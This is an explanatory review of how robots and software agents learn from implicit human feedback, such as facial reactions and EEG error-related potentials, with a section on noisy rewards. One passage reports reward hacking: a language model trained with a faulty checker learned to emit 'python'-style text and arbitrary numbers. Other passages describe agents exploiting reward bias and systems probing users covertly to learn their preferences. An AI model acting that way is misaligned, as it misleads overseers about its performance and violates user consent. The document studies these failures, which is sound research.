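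In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed reactions outside the laboratory by running a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. 49 people used it over 39 visits. The robot made 43 errors, some programmed and others genuine, such as failing to grab a coffee capsule. People reacted to 42 of them.

That figure alone does not show that a robot could find its errors by watching people, because the researchers knew when each error had happened and looked for a response, whereas a robot would have to start from the response. In this hallway, grimaces and physical help, such as reaching for a missing cup, were better signs of an error than smiles. Smiles accompanied 60% of errors, but people also smiled outside errors in 62% of visits. Grimaces followed 21% of errors and physical help followed 44%, and neither occurred at other times.

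Reactions also came late, beginning on average 18.8 seconds after an error became visible, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A few very late reactions probably raised this average, but a decoder that only considers the first few seconds after an event would still miss some reactions. People also had other things to attend to, and in 38% of visits someone used their phone. Reactions depended on what people expected as well. Three of the seven people who came back reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong, for example by saying "oh it worked this time".

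### Why some mistakes show and others do not

A dropped capsule is sudden and easy to see, but giving too much detail about a recipe is a matter of degree, and the listener may not decide it was a mistake until the robot has finished talking. In conversation, people also move their faces to speak and may have to look polite. The museum study avoided some of this by excluding people who talked during the recording.

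The presence of other people also seems to matter. In the coffee study, every member of every group reacted to errors, while some people who came alone did not. Groups gave spoken details about 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own. This fits the suggestion that people show less when alone with a machine.

How often people correct a machine may also depend on the machine. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) released data from 101 conversations between people and machines that used large language models. Outside coders marked 414 departures from the machine's intended behaviour and 224 moments when a user tried to correct it, for instance by interrupting. They counted 85 departures and 82 attempts at correction in 20 discussions with a social robot, compared with 88 departures and 27 attempts in 19 discussions with a voice assistant. The participants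 and topics differed too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the machine. The count of corrections also leaves out any annoyance that users kept to themselves.

Results from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people's reactions to failures by medical robots, makes this point about Cao and colleagues' data, because planning a trip or holding a debate is quite different from fetching medical items under time pressure.

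### A still face is not approval

Counting the absence of a frown as mild approval is risky, even though a competent agent will do most things without provoking any reaction. Participants had marked 30% of the 20 exchanges as mistakes. When one of the Ghent raters saw nothing wrong, the chance that the exchange was a mistake fell only to 27%, so an agent that took +1 each time would often be rewarding mistakes.

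More data would not solve this if people don't react to particular kinds of mistakes. Suppose the owner of a household robot gasps when it drops a glass but shows no reaction when its explanations run too long. An agent that interprets a lack of reaction as approval will learn to handle glasses carefully and to keep giving long explanations, and more data will make it more confident about both.

A safer rule is to learn nothing when there is no clear reaction. The museum agents followed this rule for key presses. When the trainer pressed nothing, they stopped learning until the next press. But the museum study's facial decoder could output only "positive" or "negative". A decoder for everyday use would need a third output for "no evidence", and would probably have to produce it often.

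Janssens and colleagues suggest that robots deliberately elicit feedback where they need it. A robot that asks "Was that clear?" would probably learn more than one that watches its listener's facial expressions. But the answer would be explicit feedback, which people may tire of giving.

### Do expressions reveal emotions?

Psychologists disagree about how much even a visible expression reveals. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common view that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression. They asked how reliable expressions are (how often angry people scowl), how specific they are (how rarely people scowl when they are not angry), and whether the answers hold across situations and cultures.

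People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but in a meta-analysis of 47 studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. Most studies did not report how often it appeared without the emotion. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight showed a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many researchers regarded as a sign of real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone when they smiled, and such interaction predicted the fighters' smiles better than how happy they said they were.

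When researchers asked students in several countries to pose emotions, the posed faces resembled the expected expressions more than people's spontaneous faces do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that different brain circuits may control deliberate and involuntary movements, or that people may pose what they believe they do instead of what they actually do. But posed faces also vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that when actors responded to detailed scenarios, only their portrayals of fear, happiness and surprise were moderately consistent.

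Researchers in the basic-emotion tradition replied in the same journal. *Mapping the Passions* argues that testing six emotions against six fixed expressions does not test how informative faces are in general. It holds that people express dozens of distinct states through combinations of face, voice and body, and that researchers need large datasets and statistical models to find the patterns. Defenders of this tradition have also given up some of its early claims. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used the large-scale approach on 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

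Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their full predicted expressions, and 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its expression correlated at 0.30 on average. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis, noting that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

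The two sides use different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, but it means that one explains only about 9% of the variation in the other. An agent that has to assign a reward after one frown would get little information from it, although many independent frowns together could be useful.

A reaction mapping only has to predict whether something went well, so it doesn't need to name emotions. DQN-TAMER's fixed values depend on the common view of facial expressions being roughly right. EMPATHIC's network learned the value of facial movements from a driving game, so it could work in that game even if Barrett and colleagues are right that the same movement means different things in different situations. In that case, though, what it learned might not apply to a task at a kitchen table.

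## A robot and a cursor that learn from brain responses

People often notice a machine's mistake without showing it on their faces, but EEG may still pick up an error-related potential (ErrP), the brief brain response to perceiving an error. Researchers have used brain responses of this kind as the only reward for a robot arm that learned which movement to make for each hand gesture, and for a cursor that learned where its user wanted it to go. Both learned within minutes, but the tasks were small, and each person first spent about 25 to 50 minutes providing data for their own decoder.

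### The brain's response to an error

According to Poole and Lee, an ErrP has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Other descriptions differ. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) subtracted the average response to a device's correct movements from the average response to its wrong ones and found a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds and a negative one at about 500.

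Some of this variation probably comes from the choice of moment from which the response is timed. Someone who presses the wrong key in a fast task tends to show a negative peak within about a tenth of a second, because the brain already has information about the movement it has just made. When a machine makes the mistake, the person has to see it first. A robot arm that starts in the wrong direction may move for a few hundred milliseconds before the error is obvious, and some observers will notice it sooner than others.

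In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) also distinguish between errors by a machine that a person is only watching and errors by a machine that is responding to the person's commands. The brain responses to these two kinds of error are similar enough that a decoder trained on one can detect the other, and their experiment relied on this.

The response probably originates in the medial frontal cortex, where the two frontal lobes face each other. Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, traced most of the activity that their decoder used to this region. They cite a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and that when an outcome differs from the prediction, dopamine signals change and alter activity in the anterior cingulate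 cortex, part of the same region. EEG is much better at timing activity than at locating it, so the evidence about the source is weaker than the evidence about the peaks.

### Why one response is hard to read

Pictures of ErrPs usually show averages. Poole and Lee, for example, plot a clear wave averaged over 185 trials from one person. A single trial looks nothing like it, because the electrodes also pick up blinks, muscle activity and other brain activity.

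Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error adds 5 microvolts to the signal at a certain moment, while unrelated activity varies with a standard deviation of 15 microvolts. Averaging $N$ trials divides this variation by $\sqrt{N}$:

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{185}} \approx 1.1$$

The response is more than four times as large as the remaining noise when 185 trials are averaged, but only a third as large as the noise in a single trial. If errors and correct actions were equally common, a decoder that used only this moment of a single trial, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, would be right about 57% of the time.

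Averaging also hides differences in timing. If the peak comes after 250 milliseconds in some trials and after 350 in others, the average shows a lower, wider wave that may not match any of them. An agent that updates its policy after every action needs a usable estimate from each trial.

### Decoding a single trial

Kim and colleagues recorded from 64 electrodes while people watched a robot arm. Their software kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 10 cycles per second, where most of the ErrP lies. This removes interference such as the hum of the mains supply, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe.

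The software also had to select the right stretch of the recording. It had the time when the arm started to move, but not the time when the person realised that the movement was wrong. After a preliminary analysis, Kim and colleagues chose two overlapping windows, one from 0.1 seconds before the movement began to 0.6 seconds after, and the other from the start of the movement to 0.7 seconds after.

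A spatial filter then combines the electrodes' signals. Suppose one electrode records the brain response and a blink, both at full strength, while another records the response at half strength and the blink at full strength. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves half of the response and none of the blink. Real recordings mix signals in more complicated ways, so Kim and colleagues used xDAWN, a method that learns from labelled recordings how much weight to give each electrode. It reduced the 64 channels to eight.

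Eight channels with 35 measurements each give 280 numbers per window. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{280} x_{280} + b$$

If the score $s$ is above a threshold, the decoder reports an ErrP. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct actions as errors. The right threshold depends on how common errors are and whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm.

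Only one in nine actions in the training data was wrong, so a decoder trained to minimise the number of mistakes would tend to predict "no error". Kim and colleagues corrected for this by weighting missed errors up to eight times as heavily as false alarms during training. They also rewarded the robot only if the decoder detected no ErrP in either window.

The two-window rule catches more errors than a single window would, but it also wrongly flags more correct actions. If each window caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct actions, and their mistakes were independent, the rule would catch 96% of errors and wrongly flag 19% of correct actions. The real windows share most of their data, so both increases should be much smaller.

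*Errare machinale est*, a review by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), found consistent evidence from over a decade of research that decoders can detect ErrPs in single trials. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* reports that accuracy in decoding mental states from single trials typically ranges from 65% to 95%. It also notes that brain patterns differ between people and between sessions with the same person, so most systems need calibration.

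### A robot that learns what gestures mean

A system can use an ErrP to correct a mistake at once, for example by undoing the last command. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) point out in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* that fewer researchers have used the signal to prevent future mistakes. Kim and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), used it this way with a robot arm.

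A person made one of three gestures above a hand-tracking sensor: moving a hand left, moving it right, or making a fist. The arm then moved left, right or forward. The gesture was a deliberate command, and the person's brain response served as the reward, so the person didn't have to tell the arm whether it had moved correctly. The reward was 0 if the decoder detected an ErrP and 1 otherwise.

The learning algorithm received only four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how tightly the hand was closed. The sensor's software did not identify the gestures for the robot, so the algorithm had to learn from the rewards which movement to make for which numbers.

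Kim and colleagues treated this as a contextual bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each action earns a reward and has no later consequences. They adapted an algorithm called LinUCB, which gives every action $a$ a score and picks the highest:

$$p_a = \theta_a^{\top} x + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad \theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the gesture. After the robot responds with action $a$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm adds $x x^{\top}$ to the matrix $A_a$, which accumulates information about the gestures that led to that action. It also adds $r x$ to the vector $b_a$, which sums the same gestures weighted by reward. The first term of the score is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for actions that the robot has rarely tried with similar gestures. Kim and colleagues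 set the bonus's weight $\alpha$ to 2.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose there is only one gesture, described by the single number 1, and $A_a$ starts at 1 and $b_a$ at 0. After $n$ tries, $k$ of them rewarded, an action's score is

$$\frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

An untried action scores 2. After one try, its score is 1.91 if it earned a reward and 1.41 if it did not. The robot therefore tries all three actions and then repeats the one that worked. That action's uncertainty bonus shrinks with every repetition, and after 18 rewarded tries its score falls just below the scores of the other two. The robot then tries a wrong action again, so this algorithm's continued exploration would cause occasional errors even with a perfect decoder.

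Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught the real one; two people did both. Two others worked with the real arm, but the researchers excluded their data because of a loose cable and a slipping electrode cap. In the simulation, a screen told participants which gesture to make. With the real arm, they chose freely among the three gestures, and the researchers used video to check whether the arm had responded correctly.

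To train the decoder, each person first watched 360 pre-programmed movements, 40 of them wrong, without making any gestures. With the real arm, this took 48 minutes, while the teaching session itself lasted 12 minutes.

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per person | 90 | 60 |
| Sensitivity (errors caught) | 95% | 87% |
| Specificity (correct actions left alone) | 86% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% | 90% |
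| Range of balanced accuracy across people | 84–99% | 73–98% |
| Wrong actions per person | 5 to 19 | 4 to 7 |
| Correct actions overall | 89% | 92% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It suits this task because a decoder that never reported an ErrP would score 50%, no matter how rare errors were. Kim and colleagues estimated that a decoder could score up to about 58% by chance for the simulated arm and 60% for the real one.

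The sensitivity figures for the real arm come from very few errors. Across the seven people, the arm made 34 wrong movements, and the decoder detected 28 of them. It detected every error for five people, but the arm made only four or five errors with each of them. It detected about half of the errors for the other two.

Choosing movements at random, the arm would get only a third of them right, so 92% is a good result. But Kim and colleagues had already trained the algorithm on another person's gestures, three times for each type, with perfect simulated feedback. They also tested one participant without this earlier training and report that learning was stable, with a balanced accuracy of 85%.

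Some evidence suggests that the arm learned from brain responses, beyond what it had learned in advance. In the simulation, it made significantly fewer errors in the second 45 actions than in the first 45, although one participant's arm hardly improved. Part of this drop in errors could reflect less exploration as the uncertainty bonus shrank. Comparing the arm with one that had learned the same things in advance but received random rewards would show how much the brain responses contributed.

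With the real arm, the people whose error responses the decoder missed most often also saw the most wrong movements. False alarms seemed to matter less. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm adding to $b_a$ only after positive feedback, but a missed error and a false alarm change $b_a$ by the same amount in opposite directions. A more likely explanation is that the robot tries the right action often, so one false alarm hardly affects that action's record. It may have tried a wrong action only once or twice, so one missed error affects the record more.

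### Devices that learn to reach a target

Kim's robot had to make only one correct movement in response to each command. Iturrate and colleagues had already shown that ErrPs can teach a device a sequence of movements without any commands. Twelve people watched three devices: a cursor on a line of nine positions, a simulated robot arm with 13 positions, and a real arm that pointed at 13 positions on a transparent panel. Only the person knew which position was the target.

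After each move, the device received +1 if the decoder found no ErrP and −1 if it did, and updated its estimates by Q-learning. It started by moving at random and had 100 moves to learn to reach the target. Each time it got there, the experimenters' software moved the device somewhere else, and it had to reach the same target again.

The decoder was right about 73% of the time, well below the figures for Kim's robot. Even so, the devices reached the known targets about 12 or 13 times in 100 moves on average, compared with about twice for a device that moved at random. The two arms learned to reach new targets about as well as those from the calibration sessions, without retraining of the decoder. But towards the end, the arms still took about twice as many moves as necessary to reach the calibration targets.

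The decoder in such experiments might be picking up eye movements, since people follow a moving arm with their eyes. Iturrate and colleagues tested whether the same decoder could distinguish directions of movement when the person's judgement was the same. It did no better than chance, so it was probably detecting the judgement.

These devices had an easier learning problem than an agent that gets a reward only at the end. A person could see at once whether a move had brought the arm closer to the target, so every move received its own evaluation. Cui and colleagues tried to get roughly this information from faces, by predicting whether an action was optimal, and failed. But Robotaxi's spectators may have found individual moves harder to judge, because the taxi could have been heading for any of several objects.

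The participants had also been told to judge every movement as correct or incorrect. Their ErrPs were involuntary, but they were paying close attention to the device. Someone who only half-watches a robot may produce fewer or weaker responses.

More recent results suggest that high accuracy is hard to achieve without calibration. In the doctoral thesis *Machine learning-based strategies for detection and application of neurobiological error-related reinforcement signals*, Xavier Fidêncio trained a general decoder on simulated brain signals and applied it to real people without adjustment. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 63% to 73% across datasets. Agents that used ErrPs to learn which action to take in response to a user's brain signals chose correctly about 72% of the time on an established dataset, but only 63% on Xavier Fidêncio's own recordings.

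### A cursor that people steered without knowing it

Zander and colleagues went further in removing deliberate control. They report that people guided a cursor to a target without being aware that they were influencing it.

The cursor jumped one node at a time on a grid, in up to eight directions, and one corner was the target. Nineteen people first watched 600 random jumps on a 4-by-4 grid to calibrate a decoder for each of them. The decoder learned to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course, using EEG from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each jump.

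Sixteen of the participants then watched a cursor that learned. If the decoder classified a jump as correct, the cursor became more likely to jump in that direction again; otherwise, it became less likely to. Zander and colleagues compared this cursor with one that kept moving at random and a simulated one that always received correct feedback.

| Typical (median) number of jumps to reach the target | 4-by-4 grid | 6-by-6 grid |
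|---|---|---|
| Random cursor | 27 | 90 |
| Cursor with feedback from brain responses | 13 | 23 |
| Cursor with perfect feedback | 10 | 14 |

On the small grid, brain responses closed 82% of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback ((27 − 13) / (27 − 10)). On the large grid, which participants had not seen during calibration, the figure was 88%. Both improvements over the random cursor were statistically significant.

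The layout made learning easier than it might appear from these numbers. The target was always in a corner, and the cursor started near the opposite corner, on the diagonal between them. It could reach the target by jumping in the same direction twice on the small grid or four times on the large one. The cursor therefore only had to learn which of eight directions the person preferred, whereas Iturrate's arms had to learn which move to make at each position.

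The brain responses also contained more information than the cursor used. About 180 milliseconds after a jump, the size of the response varied steadily with how far off course the jump was, except that the largest errors produced similar responses. An agent could use this to penalize a slightly wrong move less than a completely wrong one. Most of the gestures in the Robotaxi study would not have allowed this.

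The article says repeatedly that participants didn't know they were steering the cursor, but its main text describes no questionnaire or interview that tested this. The claim is plausible, because the cursor always moved partly at random and each person had already watched hundreds of jumps that they could not influence. Some people may still have noticed that the cursor was getting better, even if they didn't guess why.

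Participants also had to judge deliberately whether each jump was acceptable and press one of two keys, which had no effect on the cursor. The experiment therefore shows that a computer can use a judgement that a person did not mean to give it, but not that the same response would occur in someone who had no reason to evaluate the cursor.

The decoder may have detected what caught people's attention rather than what they wanted. The target was red on a grey grid, so a jump towards it may have been more striking than a jump away from it. *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control* (Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues, 2019) reported first indications that separate brain processes handle how striking a movement is and how desirable it is. The distinction matters for learning agents because a flashing warning light, for example, attracts attention whether or not anyone wants to see it.

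*The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing* is the final report of a follow-up project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). It concludes more confidently that a computer can decode a person's subjective value judgements from brain activity without the person being aware of it.

### Acting in order to provoke a response

Each jump of Zander's cursor provoked a brain response that revealed something about the person's preference. The software in the experiment did not choose jumps to get this information. A system could choose them for that purpose, a method that the DFG report calls cognitive probing.

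Suppose such a cursor has narrowed the target down to one of the two bottom corners. A jump straight down from the middle of the grid is equally good for both, so the brain response to it would not help to tell them apart. A jump to the left would be much more informative, because the person watching would see it as progress if the target were on the left and as a mistake if it were on the right. A cursor designed to learn quickly might therefore jump left, even though jumping down is certain to bring it closer to the target.

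In a game with a cursor, this takes up a second or two of the user's time. The same method could also uncover preferences that have nothing to do with the task. One of Zander and colleagues' examples of a future use is an electronic book that changes later pages according to how the reader responded to earlier ones. To learn more about the reader, it could insert an episode about divorce or religion and record the response. The reader would have no way of telling which parts of the story were there to test them.

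Zander and colleagues warn that a system that chooses its own probes can steer an interaction towards the information it is designed to collect, and that this purpose may conflict with what the user wants. In *Create no evil?*, Krol and Zander add that the technique behind the cursor could let computers learn people's preferences without their knowledge. They propose that researchers demonstrate such abuses under controlled conditions, with ethical review beforehand and a full explanation to participants afterwards, so that the public can see the risks before products reach the market.

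The recording equipment puts a practical limit on this for now. Zander's participants wore caps with 64 electrodes, so they certainly knew that someone was recording their brain activity, though they reportedly did not know how the computer was using it. If consumer headsets with fewer electrodes become common, people may wear them long enough to forget about the recording.

### Consent

People who rate an agent with buttons can stop pressing them, or hide their opinion by pressing the wrong one. They have much less control over an ErrP. According to the DFG report, people similarly cannot choose when to have emotions, or prevent a computer that is monitoring their brain activity from detecting them.

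Consent to being recorded is therefore not enough. All of Zander's participants signed a consent form after the researchers had explained the nature of the experiment and how they would record and anonymise the data. If the participants did not know they were influencing the cursor, they had agreed to the measurement without knowing one of its main uses. That may be acceptable in a harmless experiment. For other uses, Zander and colleagues say people should always have access to full information about a system's goals and actions.

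Telling people that an agent is learning from their brain responses would probably not ruin the signal. Iturrate's participants knew they were supposed to evaluate each movement, and their responses were still good enough to teach a robot arm. Knowing might change how people behave, as in the museum study, where participants who thought their expressions counted moved their mouths more, but an ErrP is harder to exaggerate than a smile.

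Consent is more difficult at work, where an employee may not feel free to refuse. Kim and colleagues suggest that a robot in a car factory could learn to fit windscreens by using the ErrPs of an experienced worker beside it. The employer could use the same recordings to see how often the worker's attention lapsed.

The law only partly covers such uses. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act lists satisfaction as an emotion, but a judgement that a robot has moved the wrong way is not obviously one, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to the windscreen robot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects brain recordings that can be linked to a person, but it has no separate category for neural data. In the United States,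 California and Colorado amended their privacy laws in 2024 to classify neural data as sensitive. Colorado's amendment covers only data intended for identifying people, so it may not protect recordings of a headset user's preferences when the user's identity is already known.

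## Training game and robot-arm agents with unreliable brain signals

A decoder can misread more than a quarter of a person's brain responses and still help train an agent, because it reports errors more often after wrong actions than after right ones. But its mistakes also change which behaviour earns the most reward, and more data does not always help. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from people who watched an agent move through a maze, and trained decoders to detect error-related potentials (ErrPs). Averaged over 12 people, the decoders correctly classified 73% of responses to wrong actions and 70% of responses to right ones.

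### What decoding mistakes do to a reward

If the agent loses 1 point every time the decoder reports an ErrP, it loses an average of 0.73 points for a wrong action and 0.30 for a right one, because the decoder raises a false alarm for 30% of right actions. The agent has to try each of two actions, one right and one wrong, about nine times before the difference between their average losses is twice its standard error.

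The expected difference is known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 0.73 + 0.70 - 1 = 0.43$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the role of $J$ when language models learn from an automatic checker of their answers. If the checker's mistakes are random and $J$ is positive, their theory predicts that the model will eventually learn to answer correctly, and that noise only affects how long this takes. It predicts that the model will learn nothing if $J$ is zero and will learn to give wrong answers if $J$ is negative.

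In practice, a positive $J$ does not guarantee that an agent will learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one language model that improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were randomly reversed. With correct rewards it reached 76%. Another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.4, just below the maze decoders' average.

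The decoder's accuracy also varied widely between people. In the maze study, it correctly classified 80% of wrong actions and 85% of right ones for the person with the clearest responses, but 60% and 56% for the person with the least clear responses. An agent would need roughly 28 times as many repetitions with the second person to tell two actions apart with the same confidence.

### A charge for every correct step

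The average reward in this example has a fixed part and a part that depends on the action:

$$\bar{r} = -0.30 - 0.43\,w$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. The fixed part does no harm to the language models in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Their training method compares several answers to the same question, so a penalty that applies to every answer cancels out. But an agent that adds up its rewards over many steps receives the penalty at every step, which lowers the total reward more in long episodes than in short ones.

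Suppose a robot is ten correct steps away from a goal worth 2 points, and one wrong step away from a ledge, where falling ends the episode. With an average penalty of 0.30 per correct step, walking to the goal earns 2 − (10 × 0.30) = −1 on average. Stepping off the ledge earns −0.73 on average, so the robot learns to fall. With a perfect decoder, walking to the goal would earn 2 points and stepping off the ledge would earn −1.

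*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. Early in training the rewards tend to be negative, and agents often end the episode to avoid more of them. But in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), negative rewards worked well in grid worlds where an episode could end only with success. Where it could end in other ways, the agents finished sooner but succeeded less often.

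*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that human trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. An agent that values future reward highly can then collect more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal, because the reward stops when it gets there.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) gives a general method for correcting the fixed penalty from false alarms when the decoder's error rates are known. For the maze decoders, the method gives a penalty of 1.63 for each alarm and a reward of 0.70 for each action without one, so wrong actions average −1 and right ones 0. This does not make a single brain response more informative, because the noise grows by the same factor as the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong actions. The method also works only if the error rates are the same for every action.

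### Most alarms become false as the agent improves

Even if the decoder stays the same, an alarm means less when mistakes are rare.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Alarms per 100 actions | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 | 71% |
| 20% | 39 | 38% |
| 5% | 32 | 11% |

An agent that compares average penalties can cope with this in principle, because the averages stay the same. But a system that undoes a move after each alarm would usually undo a good one. Late in training, the alarms also add a lot of noise to the reward, and the agent can learn little new from them.

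Xu and colleagues used two obvious remedies. They gave the brain responses less weight as training went on, and they collected them before the agent had improved.

### Mistakes that depend on the action

If the decoder misses 27% of every kind of wrong action, wrong actions all receive the same average penalty, and the right action still receives the smallest. The right action may no longer receive the smallest penalty if the decoder misses some kinds of mistake more often than others.

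In the maze, the decoders detected 77% of wrong moves to a new square but 72% of failures to move. With a penalty of 1 per alarm, an agent would therefore be penalized less on average for bumping into a wall than for going the wrong way. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues report no statistical test of it, but like any systematic error, it would not average out. Right moves still drew a much smaller average penalty than either mistake.

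A larger difference could make a wrong action score better than the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to walk around a table to fetch a cup. Its first step leads away from the cup, so people often take it for a mistake, and it sets off an alarm 60% of the time. Standing still is less noticeable and sets off an alarm only 50% of the time, so the robot will learn to stand still.

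Xu and colleagues suggest that people care more about some errors than others. A simpler explanation is that a wrong move is easier to see, because the agent appears in a new square, whereas an agent that hits a wall only blinks. If so, the bias comes from the display rather than from what people want.

Research on language models suggests how much harm such errors can do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately unreliable checkers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did a checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format. But when a checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. By the end, fewer than 1% of its answers were correct, compared with 86% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

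If people's brains hardly respond to a particular mistake, the agent can make it every time without being penalized, as with an answer that contains "python". Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A decoder's average accuracy, measured before training, may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will learn from it.

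### From recorded games to a reward

Xu and colleagues wanted to speed up learning in games where the only other reward was the result. They built three:

- In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right along a row of 20 squares to a target at most three squares from where it starts.
- In Catch, an egg falls through a 10-by-10 grid, and a cart at the bottom has to be in the right column to catch it.
- In Maze, the agent moves in four directions through a 10-by-10 grid to a fixed target.

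Five people watched an agent play, with one action every 1.5 seconds. The simplest design, called full access, uses a brain response to every action during learning and subtracts a penalty for each detected ErrP. Full access sped up learning in Maze, but needed about 2,070 responses per training run, or 52 minutes of watching. Each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game, so these agents probably learned from reused recordings.

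The researchers' main method needs responses only to games that finish before training starts. The agent therefore learns from earlier reactions (replayed feedback) rather than from reactions to its own actions as it learns (live feedback).

The games come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that mostly repeats moves that have led to wins but also tries rarely used ones. A person watches 10 or 20 of these games, and the decoder labels each move as right or wrong. Because the labels come from games with many mistakes, they do not become less reliable as the new agent improves.

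The next step is a model of the observer. Xu and colleagues assume that the person has a value $Q(s,a)$ in mind for every move $a$ in every position $s$, and would choose moves with these probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

This is a soft-Q policy. It gives better moves a higher probability, and a lower $\tau$ raises the probability of the best move. If $\tau$ is 1 and a person values one of four moves at 2 and the others at 0, they would choose the best move 71% of the time and each of the others about 10% of the time.

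A neural network then learns values that fit the labels. Each move labelled right adds $\pi(a \mid s)$ to the total that training maximises, and each move labelled wrong adds $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose the decoder labels the same move right seven times and wrong three times. The total is $7\pi + 3(1 - \pi) = 3 + 4\pi$, which is highest when $\pi$ is as close to 1 as possible, so the majority label determines what the network learns about that move.

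Twenty games provided only about 500 labels, but the maze has up to 400 combinations of position and move. Many of these combinations must have had one label or none, so the network also had to generalise from similar positions.

The last step turns these values into an auxiliary reward for reward shaping:

$$r_a(s,a) = Q(s,a) + t(s) - \gamma \max_{a'}\,[\,Q(s',a') + t(s')\,]$$

Q-learning computes values from rewards, whereas this formula computes a move's reward by subtracting the discounted value of the best next move from the move's own value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a move worth 0.9 that leads to a position where the best move is worth 1 has a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A move worth 0.4 that leads to a position where the best move is worth 0.8 has a reward of 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32.

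The term $t(s)$ depends only on the position, so it does not change which move is best there. A second network learns it by making the auxiliary rewards as close to zero as possible for both labelled moves and randomly sampled unlabelled ones. This smooths out jumps caused by missing or wrong labels. It probably also removes much of the fixed penalty per step, although that penalty would do little harm in Catch because the egg's fall determines how long an episode lasts.

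The agent's total reward is $r_e + \beta r_a$, where $r_e$ is the game's own reward. The weight $\beta$ fades with the number of games $e$ that the agent has played:

$$\beta(e) = 3e^{-e/80}$$

The weight starts at 3 and is divided by 2.718 every 80 games, so it is 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. As with DQN-TAMER's fading weight, wrong labels can slow the agent down but should not determine how it finally plays. Xu and colleagues chose 3 and 80 because those values worked best in their experiments.

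### Speed and transfer between games

Calibrating a decoder requires knowing which actions are wrong. For an unsolved task, this information may not exist, and if it does, the agent could learn from it directly. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether a decoder trained on one game would work on another. The table shows the AUC averaged over the five people.

| Tested on | Trained on the same game | Trained on another game |
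|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 (Catch), 0.69 (Wobble) |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 (Maze) |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 (Maze) |

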